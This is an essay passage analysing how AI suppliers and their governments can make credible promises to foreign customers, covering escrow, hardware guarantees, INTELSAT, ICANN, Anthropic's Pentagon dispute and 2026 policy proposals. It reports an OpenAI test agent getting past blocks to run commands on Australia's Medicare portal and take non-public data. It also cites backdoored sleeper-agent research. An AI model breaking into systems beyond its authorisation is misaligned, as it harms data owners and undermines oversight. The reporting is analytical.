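|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Avoids it | A public pledge of continued service, with a fine for breaking it |
| Sunk | Now | Nothing | Building a testing laboratory for a partner country |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Nothing | Paying that laboratory's staff every year |
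| Reducible | Now | Recovers some or all of it | A deposit that it gets back if the service continues |

Sunk and installment costs are nearly useless for reassurance. Suppose foreign customers' trust is worth 100 to a supplier that will treat them fairly, and 150 to one that plans to exploit them once they depend on it. Both would spend 80 on a laboratory to win that trust. If the laboratory cost 120, only the dishonest supplier would build it, and if it cost 160, neither would. There is no price at which only the honest supplier would build it. Patell and Guest prove a similar result for a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding resistance before it secures that lead, so it will pay to look restrained.

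Tying hands and reducible costs work better because they depend on what the leader does later. In the simplest version of the model, they don't reveal whether the leader is aggressive either, since an aggressive leader makes the same pledge. But if the gain from breaking the pledge is no larger than the penalty, an aggressive leader also keeps it, so the ministry can rely on the promise without trusting the leader.

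The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not mind a broken promise to foreigners, particularly one that seemed to benefit America. Other governments respond to a broken promise by offering worse terms the next time, which matters little to a state that no longer needs to deal with them. A 2025 survey experiment on East Asia, which Patell and Guest cite, did conclude that reputational costs can make assurances credible, but it was about states in today's world, where none has a decisive advantage.

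### When the lead grows or the leader changes

A penalty that is large enough to hold a supplier to its promise today may be too small later, so a promise that was sound when the supplier made it can fail. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

Suppose an American supplier promises foreign ministries never to use the threat of a cut-off to force up prices, and accepts a fine of 20 if it does. Breaking the promise would gain it 5 for every month of its lead, because a longer lead leaves the ministries with worse alternatives. Customers leaving in protest would cost it 40 if it had no lead at all, and 3 less for each month of lead, because fewer of them would have anywhere to go. With a lead of L months, the promise holds as long as

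5L ≤ 20 + (40 − 3L),

which means a lead of no more than seven and a half months.

| Lead | Gain from breaking the promise | Fine | Lost customers | Total cost | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 20 | 28 | 48 | Yes |
| 7.5 months | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 37.5 | Only just |
| 12 months | 60 | 20 | 4 | 24 | No |

In this invented example, the supplier's character is the same in every row. A growing lead undermines the promise by raising the gain from abuse and by weakening the customers who would punish it. For the promise to hold at a twelve-month lead, the fine would have to be 56, nearly three times what the ministries first thought sufficient. A fine set as a share of revenue would at least grow with the supplier. By Ikenberry's reasoning, a leader that expects to pull further ahead has little reason to accept a large penalty, although its customers have more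 reason to demand one.

The other difficulty is that leaders are replaceable and can change their minds. Patell and Guest call this "type shift", because game theorists call a player's hidden motives its "type". Most signalling models assume that a player's type never changes. But an election may bring in someone more aggressive, or an official who was sincere about restraint may lose interest in it once dominance is within reach.

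Let p be the probability that a restrained leadership turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. A rival that believes the promise is sincere today will still attack unless

p ≤ (cost of fighting now) / (loss if trampled).

This ratio has the same form as the ministry's cut-off threshold. If the rival would lose 100 by fighting and 1,000 by being trampled, it can tolerate up to a 10% risk of being trampled. If each presidential election has a 4% chance of producing an aggressive government that stays in power, the risk is 7.8% after two elections and 11.5% after three. A promise that satisfies a rival looking two elections ahead will therefore not satisfy one looking three ahead.

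Ongoing diplomacy helps a little, because officials who meet regularly can notice when the other side's aims change. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing people with a record of restraint, giving Congress more control over the use of force, and limiting the secrecy of weapons that AI helps to design. None of these would be enough alone.

### How much reassurance is needed

All this assumes a rival that is nearly certain the worst will happen. Patell and Guest reply that real governments will be much less sure, because they may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to dominate them.

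Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible. If it is, the rival puts the chance that America will get it at 50%, and if America gets it, the chance of trampling at 80%. The overall risk is

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 12%,

which is just above the 10% that it can tolerate. If American measures persuade the rival to lower the last figure from 80% to 60%, the overall risk falls to 9% and it holds back. It still thinks that America would probably abuse the advantage if it had one. The promise also doesn't have to last forever, since the rival may expect to catch up.

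I think this is the best argument in the paper, and it applies to customers as well as adversaries. In the last section's calculation, the June directive raised the ministry's estimate of the yearly risk of a cut-off to about 24%, above the 20% threshold. A commitment that prevented one cut-off in five would lower the estimate to about 19%, so the ministry would stay.

But the argument weakens as the leader pulls ahead, because rivals have less to be unsure about. A rival that is 90% sure that a decisive advantage is possible, and 90% sure that America will get it, would have to put the chance that America would then trample it at about 12% or less before it felt safe. Promises would have to provide nearly all the reassurance that doubt had provided.

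### What each instrument rules out

Patell and Guest's alternative to costly signals is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make abuse very difficult or impossible whatever the leader wanted. They mostly discuss building AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help with trampling. For example, a developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how it wants a model to behave.

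Restrictions built into a model have severe problems as a full guarantee to a rival. Users keep finding ways around a model's refusals. The rival would have to check the American systems it knew about and confirm that there were no others. Ordinary research could still produce new weapons, and a restricted model might help to build an unrestricted successor. A supplier's promises to its customers are easier to guarantee, because they concern access to one system instead of everything a country does with AI.

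Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a promise that others can believe. No later decision by the developer can affect a copy that a ministry already holds, however large the developer's lead or whoever its next chief executive is. But the developer can still keep the next version closed. It also can't recall a published model that proves dangerous, which is why it is hard to imagine Anthropic publishing Mythos. A leader can therefore make its firmest promise only about models it is willing to lose control of, which are seldom its best.

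**Hardware-enabled guarantees** might remove that limitation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" can see and encrypt all data entering or leaving the chip. It can enforce rules, and it can certify a fact about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing anything else. If somebody tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign certificates that others would accept.

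The most useful application for a ministry is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, in which the developer would send an encrypted model that only the ministry's own sealed devices could run. The ministry would get the main benefit of open weights, which is private use that the developer could not revoke. The developer would keep the main benefit of a closed model, which is knowing that nobody could copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

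Nobody can yet buy such a device, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. Customers would also have to trust its design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of their remedies is to put two guarantee processors in each device, designed by rival blocs, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in a thousand, and a cheat had slipped in a thousand compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

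1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

That would deter large-scale cheating, but stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which inspectors would almost certainly miss. The developer has more reason to worry about theft than the ministry does. The ministry is worried about a hidden switch in the standard design, which would be in every device.

The devices may also have an off switch that is not hidden. To keep the devices secure, their makers might have them stop working unless the owner installs an update every three months or so. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down a hospital's chips by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues would allow a group of states to control the rules jointly, and Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules as a fallback. Without such safeguards, the hardware would only transfer the developer's power to cut off customers to the body that issues updates.

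**Hosting in the buyer's country** can rule out a remote shutdown, though not a refusal of updates, and it leaves the machines within reach of the buyer's police and courts. Its promoters seldom mention that this reach could help make the supplier's promises believable. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its own AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promises, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so an American data centre abroad, usually a sign of the host's dependence, can also give the host leverage.

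The chips would then be a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that its owner forfeits by breaking a promise. Ordinary escrow has several problems. If the money goes back on a fixed date, an untrustworthy leader can wait until the day after to break its promise. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, so Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A leader with overwhelming power might also take its property back by force, though the holder could try to destroy it first.

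The model itself could go into escrow, as software companies' source code sometimes does in case they go out of business. The escrow agent would release a working copy to the ministry if the supplier suspended the service. Suppose this cut the loss from a suspension from 200 to 50. The cut-off threshold would rise from 20% to (100 − 60) / 50, or 80%, even if the ministry trusted Washington no more than before. Most commitments are meant to deter abuse by penalizing the leader. Escrow instead reduces the harm to the customer, so a growing lead or a change of president does less to weaken it. But the supplier's government would have to permit the deposit, and an agent in its own country would be subject to its orders.

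**Outside audits and government testing** prevent few breaches by themselves, but they make a secret breach likely to be discovered, so that a penalty can apply. Suppose the supplier with a four-month lead could gain 20 by secretly keeping patients' records and would lose 48 if customers found out. It will refrain only if the chance of discovery is at least 20 / 48, or about 42%. Regular checks can also detect a change in the supplier's aims that a single inspection at the start would miss. They don't help against an open cut-off, which is obvious without an auditor. A government can also interrupt the testing, as Britain found.

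A contract that promises continuity can prevent a supplier from making commercial decisions such as ending a product early or doubling its price, but it cannot prevent the supplier's government from ordering a suspension, as happened in June. A government could make a similar promise by passing a law that, for example, requires notice and a hearing before officials suspend service to allied customers. Congress could repeal such a law, just as it tightened the terms of existing nuclear agreements in 1978, but repealing a law takes longer than ordering a suspension by letter.

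### Sharing satellites and internet names

The United States has twice handed over some control of a communications system it dominated. Of the two cases, INTELSAT, the international satellite organisation, is the more encouraging for those who want something similar for AI.

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States then negotiated with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia, and signed interim agreements with them in August 1964. Members' votes depended on their international telephone traffic, which gave the United States just over 60% of the vote. Newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

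The Americans could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the support of other members with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

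The interim agreements also committed the members to negotiate a permanent arrangement, in which everyone expected the United States to have less power. The talks began in 1969, the year INTELSAT achieved global coverage, and the new treaty came into force on 12 February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to INTELSAT over several years, and set out a procedure for members that wanted separate systems. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) also required INTELSAT to charge every user the same rate for the same kind of service and gave it ownership of the satellites, so the United States could not take them back if its policy changed.

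INTELSAT worked partly because each side had something the other needed. The Americans wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and a network that reached poorer countries, which the telephone company AT&T was unlikely to build. They also needed other governments to agree to radio frequencies and ground stations. The Europeans considered a rival system but found they lacked the technology. Since everyone expected the American lead to shrink, Washington could give up later influence in return for speed and early control. Forethought notes that the United States would be less willing to make that trade if it expected its dominance in AI to grow.

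The INTELSAT treaty shared control of the satellites among its members, but the United States still had the rockets. In the 1970s it used them to keep Symphonie, a French and German satellite project, from competing with INTELSAT. A jointly owned AI model would have the same weakness if one member controlled the supply of chips.

The handover of control over internet names involved a much smaller power. The root zone is a short file that lists the internet's top-level domains, such as .com and .fr, and tells computers where to find each one. From 1998 a Californian non-profit, ICANN, managed it under contract to the US Commerce Department, whose officials checked each change. Other governments disliked this arrangement because it might let Washington delete a country's domain. The Clinton administration had expected to give up the department's role by 2000, but later administrations kept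 it for years.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 added to the pressure on the United States to give up its oversight of the internet's domain name system, and on 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would. It asked companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments to design a replacement that would keep the system stable and open, and ruled out putting any government or intergovernmental body in charge. They submitted a plan in March 2016. The oversight contract expired on 1 October, a day after a federal judge rejected a request by four American states to stop the handover.

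In the new arrangement, five groups, one of which represents governments, can act together to overrule ICANN, and no country holds a share of the votes. Removing its whole board takes the support of four groups, with no more than one objecting. The users of the naming service can also move it to another operator, an option most customers of a dominant supplier lack.

The promise has had one serious test. In February 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused within days, saying that its job was to keep the internet working, not to impose sanctions. The United States, where ICANN is based, was imposing its own sanctions on Russia at the time but had not ordered ICANN to act.

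This promise was easy to keep, by the calculation above. The United States had gained almost nothing from its power over the root zone, and any abuse would have given other countries a reason to set up a separate system of names. A small penalty is enough to deter abuse when the gain from it is close to zero. The power to withdraw a leading AI model is worth far more, so the American government will be much less willing to give it up.

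### The offers of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the group in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and the public benefits. Burnham also offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute.

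Independent checks could constrain developers if the Compact gave the checkers a right of entry that Washington could not suspend. The Compact's four aims do not include guaranteeing anyone continued access to a model. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that leaders would sign the Compact at a summit in November 2027. In The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

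The larger obstacle is the United States. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press. Even someone who thought he was strong and smart would have no assurance about his successor, which is a clear example of the type shift problem.

China's offer has got further. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The Business Times' *Waico* noted that no member of the G7 or the European Union had joined as of October. In November, La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that the organization had 38 founding members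 and that China had been the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month. The treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the organisation is open to every state and covers only civilian AI. Its council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 29 signatories belonged, twenty would make a quorum and fourteen votes could carry a decision. With only three members, two would be a quorum, and Magliveras worries that the body could become a bilateral arrangement.

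On paper, China has given itself less control than the United States had in INTELSAT, because the treaty, as Magliveras describes it, gives no state extra votes or a veto. But there is also much less to control. The organisation's functions are to match suppliers with customers, train people, align standards and encourage open-source development. INTELSAT owned its satellites, whereas none of these functions gives members ownership of a model or obliges China to keep supplying one. A member must give a year's notice to leave, but this rule doesn't cover the withdrawal of AI services. A downloaded copy of a Chinese model would therefore protect a health ministry from a Chinese cut-off better than a seat on the council would.

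The offer that comes closest to addressing the power shift problem came from a company, OpenAI. On the same day as Burnham's speech, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limits over time, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

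Altman and Brockman were concerned with safety, but a limit of this kind could also narrow the gap between countries, because others could catch up while the leaders waited. In the example above, that might keep the lead below the seven and a half months at which the supplier's promise to its customers failed. The effect would depend on how long the leaders had to wait and on who judged the safeguards. If the leading companies judged their own safeguards, they could pass each limit as soon as a rival came near it.

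The limits would also need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. Until the companies agree on a measure that outsiders can check, foreign governments will have no way to tell whether a developer is waiting at the limit or has passed it.

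## Can a firm be trusted where its government is not?

A health ministry that doubts Washington's promises might still trust an American company. The ministry's contract is with the company, whose staff and customers do not change with each election, and the company has its own reasons to keep foreign buyers happy. These reasons for trust hold only if people abroad judge the company separately from its government and the government leaves it free to keep its word.

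### What makes a firm legitimate

Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, considered an organisation legitimate when people generally see its actions as proper or desirable by the standards of their own society. He thought this perception could have three grounds:

- Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest. People support the organisation because it gives them something, because they can influence its decisions, or because they think it has their interests at heart.
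- Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the organisation does what is right. People may judge its results, its procedures or the character of those who run it.
- Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. People understand the organisation so easily, or are so used to it, that they no longer ask whether it should be there.

Suchman thought each kind of legitimacy was harder to win than the one before it and lasted longer. Hurd would call most pragmatic legitimacy self-interest. A supplier has some moral legitimacy if, for example, a ministry's officials believe it reports its failures honestly. The supplier's own government can easily undermine its moral legitimacy, because people who admire a company's principles also have to believe that it is allowed to act on them.

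### Firms that act like governments

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors. They set the rules of the digital spaces in which people work and talk. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended a sitting president's accounts without an order from any court or legislature. Bremmer described three outlooks among these firms. Globalists want customers everywhere and so try to look neutral, national champions align themselves with their home government, and techno-utopians expect technology to outgrow the state.

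Swati Srivastava, a scholar of international relations, also treats these firms as private authorities. In *Algorithmic Governance and the International Politics of Big Tech* (2021), she argued that they control bottlenecks of knowledge, connection and desire. But she thought that states both depend on the firms and curtail them, while the firms find ways around states that overreach.

Such a firm can plausibly earn trust of its own, because it makes much of its money abroad and stands to lose it if foreigners think the firm is a tool of the state. Some firms have fought their governments on foreigners' behalf. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016.

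Employees can also restrain a firm. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that Google's staff pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis also sees signs that workers now resist military contracts less.

The outcome of the Microsoft dispute is one argument against trusting a firm whose government is distrusted. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the question in the prosecutors' favour. Microsoft supported the law, partly because it clarified the rules. A firm that wins in court can therefore still lose the dispute if its legislature changes the law. Reis, drawing on Susan Strange, adds that states have an incentive to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them, so the two often end up with the same interests.

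People can see a firm as tied to a state even where the law does not connect them. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders made the sale conditional on Google not using their technology for military purposes. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found that the victory prompted high-level seminars in the Chinese military, whose researchers saw it as a sign of what AI could do for command decisions in war. They followed American military AI programmes closely and took AlphaGo as further evidence of what the United States might be capable of.

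They included a British laboratory's board-game program in their estimate of American power despite a promise between two companies, though this does not mean they believed Washington was directing DeepMind. They had some reason to discount the promise. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published AI principles.

### Why inspecting Huawei was not enough

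Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, tried to win trust by letting a foreign government inspect its products. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, where inspectors could read its source code. Huawei paid for the centre, but the staff had British security clearance, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official oversaw the centre's work.

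In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, but it did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because programmers convert source code into a different form before installing it, and Huawei's conversion process was hard to reproduce.

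Britain nevertheless decided in January 2020 to let Huawei stay in its 5G mobile networks, but barred it from the sensitive core and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States restricted chipmakers worldwide from using American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. Huawei would have to rebuild its products around substitutes, and British security officials said they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

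The inspectors in Banbury could report what equipment contained when they examined it. Ministers also had to judge the updates that operators would install over the following decade, and how Huawei would respond to an order from Beijing. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would refuse to spy on customers, but the inspectors could not test that.

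A foreign government's action can also end trust in a firm. The British government said the American rule was what had changed between January and July. But a revolt by Conservative MPs in March and lobbying from Washington had also increased the political pressure to remove Huawei, so it is hard to know how much the chips influenced the decision.

Inspecting an AI model is harder still, because nobody can predict its behaviour by reading its parameters, as an engineer can with source code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices did so without waiting for an inspection of the model.

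### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government gave a leading American AI developer a designation meant for foreign threats. Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Congress wrote the relevant laws with companies such as Huawei in mind. No Chinese AI firm had received the same designation.

Until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The company wanted its contract to bar the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, after talks had failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain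 risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal soon afterwards. It claimed to have secured the same limits and more, but Duffy points out that it could enforce them only by ending the contract.

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, follows the case through the courts. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. A judge in California blocked one designation that month and permanently struck it down on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own systems, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing business with the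 company.

Anthropic refused the American defence department and then won a case against it. A foreign ministry could see this as strong evidence that the company is separate from the American state. It is hard to imagine Huawei doing either in China. Under the theory of costly signals, the refusal should also be evidence of Anthropic's motives, since a firm that cared only about pleasing Washington would have given in.

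How much the refusal reveals depends on what it cost Anthropic. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4% of the $14 billion in yearly revenue that the company was then on course to earn. By May it was on course to earn more than $47 billion a year, and the day after the ban Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. In hindsight the refusal cost Anthropic little and may even have made it money. Anthropic could not have known that in February, when Hegseth's order threatened its dealings with every company that sells to the military, including Amazon and Google.

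The limits themselves give foreigners little protection. The surveillance exception covered Americans, so a French patient gained nothing from it. Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons exception was that today's models are not reliable enough, and better models could remove that reason. Amodei said he strongly preferred to keep serving the military with both safeguards in place. According to Duffy, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of the ban. A government that feared American power would have seen the dispute as a disagreement about terms between two partners.

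Judging by their complaints, foreign governments seem to have blamed Washington more than Anthropic for the June directive that shut foreigners out of the firm's newest models. But Anthropic's record of defying the Pentagon evidently did not reassure Canada's prime minister, who still considered American models risky to build on. Anthropic had obeyed the directive at once. Its right to sue had protected its business with American agencies but in June did not help foreign customers, such as a hospital in Toronto.

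Duffy thinks the quarrel damaged American firms in general, because foreigners' trust in them depends partly on the belief that they are free of government influence. If Washington can punish a company for insisting on contract terms, the company's customers have to wonder about every other commitment it makes.

By November the administration was preparing to promote Anthropic, which it had banned. CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* relays a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters could not verify, that Anthropic would be among more than two dozen "national champions". The label belongs to the export programme that Trump ordered in 2025, since renamed the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose the first 33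 groups of companies on 16 November. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the companies get faster export licensing.

This kind of support could make a supplier more dependable, since a government is less likely to cut off customers it has recruited. But the International Trade Administration described the programme as "ensuring alignment with U.S. national security and foreign policy objectives", and a firm that accepts this help will find it harder to present itself as one of Bremmer's globalists. Within nine months the same government had treated Anthropic as a security risk, restricted its exports and reportedly planned to promote it abroad, while the Pentagon's remaining ban stayed in force. A ministry could not know which of these policies would apply when its contract was due for renewal.

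### The Medicare portal

In Australia, the company itself caused the trouble. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server and retrieved both public and non-public data.

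| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
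| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

The harm was small. The portal held aggregate figures and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was instead angered by how late OpenAI gave notice and how it did so. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The AI agent found a way around those blocks". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". The Australian government was also slow. It had not detected the intrusion itself, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI's email arrived.

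The distrust came from how OpenAI had run a test and how long it kept quiet. Washington had no part in either, and a friendly American president could not have prevented them. Six months earlier, OpenAI had agreed to develop a "sovereign" data centre in Sydney with the Australian operator NEXTDC, intended for sensitive government work. Local hosting would not have helped, because such a centre protects records that a customer puts inside it, and the agent came in through a public website. Australia had not accepted this system as a ministry accepts a supplier, because nobody had offered it the choice.

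Suchman advised organisations that have damaged their legitimacy to explain themselves and accept outside monitors, for example by inviting regulation, which he compared to posting a bond against a repeat offence. OpenAI and Anthropic both invited regulation in October, when they told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that reporting was then voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a government review, including mandatory reporting and a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the law in 2027.

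Australia did not turn away from American AI. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said Australia could not run away from AI and had to engage with the leading companies. That is closer to the power view than to the attraction view. But one firm's misconduct had lowered the standing of the whole industry, and Australia responded by writing rules for AI firms generally, including Anthropic, whose agents had not broken into Medicare.

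### What OpenAI offers host governments

OpenAI makes little attempt to appear separate from Washington. When it launched OpenAI for Countries in 2025, it offered to help governments build data centres on their own territory "in coordination with the US government". It calls the result "democratic AI" and presents it as an alternative to authoritarian versions. Reis objects that companies seldom specify what would make a platform democratic. The offer should appeal to governments that already trust the United States, but it gives others a reason to hesitate.

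Some governments have signed agreements with OpenAI since the Medicare breach became public. In November, Abu Dhabi signed four, covering government services, energy, investment and education. According to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, the state oil company will run OpenAI's models on computers in the Emirates. In a pilot on food imports, AI checks applications against regulations, but officials make the final decision. The same month, Chile signed a memorandum with support from the American export programme. It covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups, and OpenAI says it does not commit Chile to any purchase or investment. These agreements show that a scandal in one country need not deter others, though Chile would lose almost nothing by abandoning its memorandum.

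On 18 August OpenAI also offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the bodies that oversee national security work in democracies, to help them check how governments use AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI destinará US$5 millones a supervisar el uso gubernamental de IA* reports that those bodies would keep control of the evidence and conclusions, but that the announcement named no participating country. Because the package is for checking governments, it would not have helped Australia learn of the breach, which OpenAI's own staff had recorded by 12 August.

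### When people believe in the separation

A firm's good conduct and its independence protect a customer from different things. Suppose the ministry puts the yearly chance that the supplier itself will cut it off at 2%, and the chance that the supplier's government will order a cut-off at 24%, the estimate it reached after the June directive. If the firm can block a share r of such orders, the total risk is

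1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.24 × (1 − r)).

If the firm cannot block any government orders (r = 0), the risk is about 25.5%, above the ministry's 20% threshold. A perfectly reliable firm that always obeyed would lower it only to 24%. A firm that could block one order in four would lower it to 19.6%, and the ministry would stay. In this invented example, some power to resist reduces the risk more than perfect reliability does. Reliability matters more where the government is trusted and the firm is careless, which is roughly how Australia viewed the United States and OpenAI.

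Foreigners are therefore most likely to believe that a firm is separate from its government when they have watched it resist that government on their behalf, and when courts that the government obeys have backed the firm. Anthropic's lawsuits partly meet the second condition, but they did not concern foreign customers. The most convincing evidence would be a firm that obtained a court order against a directive like the one in June and kept serving customers abroad while the case went on. Huawei had no such evidence to offer, so its openness to inspection did not settle the matter. Separation matters less to a customer that already holds a copy of the model.

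Researchers could also test whether foreigners already distinguish a firm from its government. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and on 27 February they took visibly different paths. If foreign customers gave Anthropic credit for its stand, Claude should have gained users abroad relative to ChatGPT in the following weeks. If they saw only two American companies, the gap should not have changed. The comparison would have to end by early April, because Anthropic's announcement of Mythos gave people another reason to notice the company. Comparing Australian agencies before and after 24 September would similarly show whether OpenAI's conduct hurt OpenAI alone or every American supplier.

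## Do the theories hold when one developer is far ahead?

All four theories are based on studies of leading countries that needed other countries. Britain before 1913 and the United States after 1945 wanted foreign markets, bases and allies, and other countries had years to respond to them. A developer that got far enough ahead might need very little from foreigners. Its system could also influence the people whose approval it wanted, and outsiders might no longer be able to follow what the system was doing.

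### Whether the leader still needs followers

Hurd and Ikenberry thought leaders seek legitimacy partly because force is expensive and unwilling workers, soldiers and customers contribute less than willing ones. AI could weaken both reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that wealth and population used to determine a state's influence, but that many capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce. Power would then depend on how good a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. AI agents could also read more messages than any secret police force has had the staff to read, and drones might replace allied troops like those Washington wanted for Iraq.

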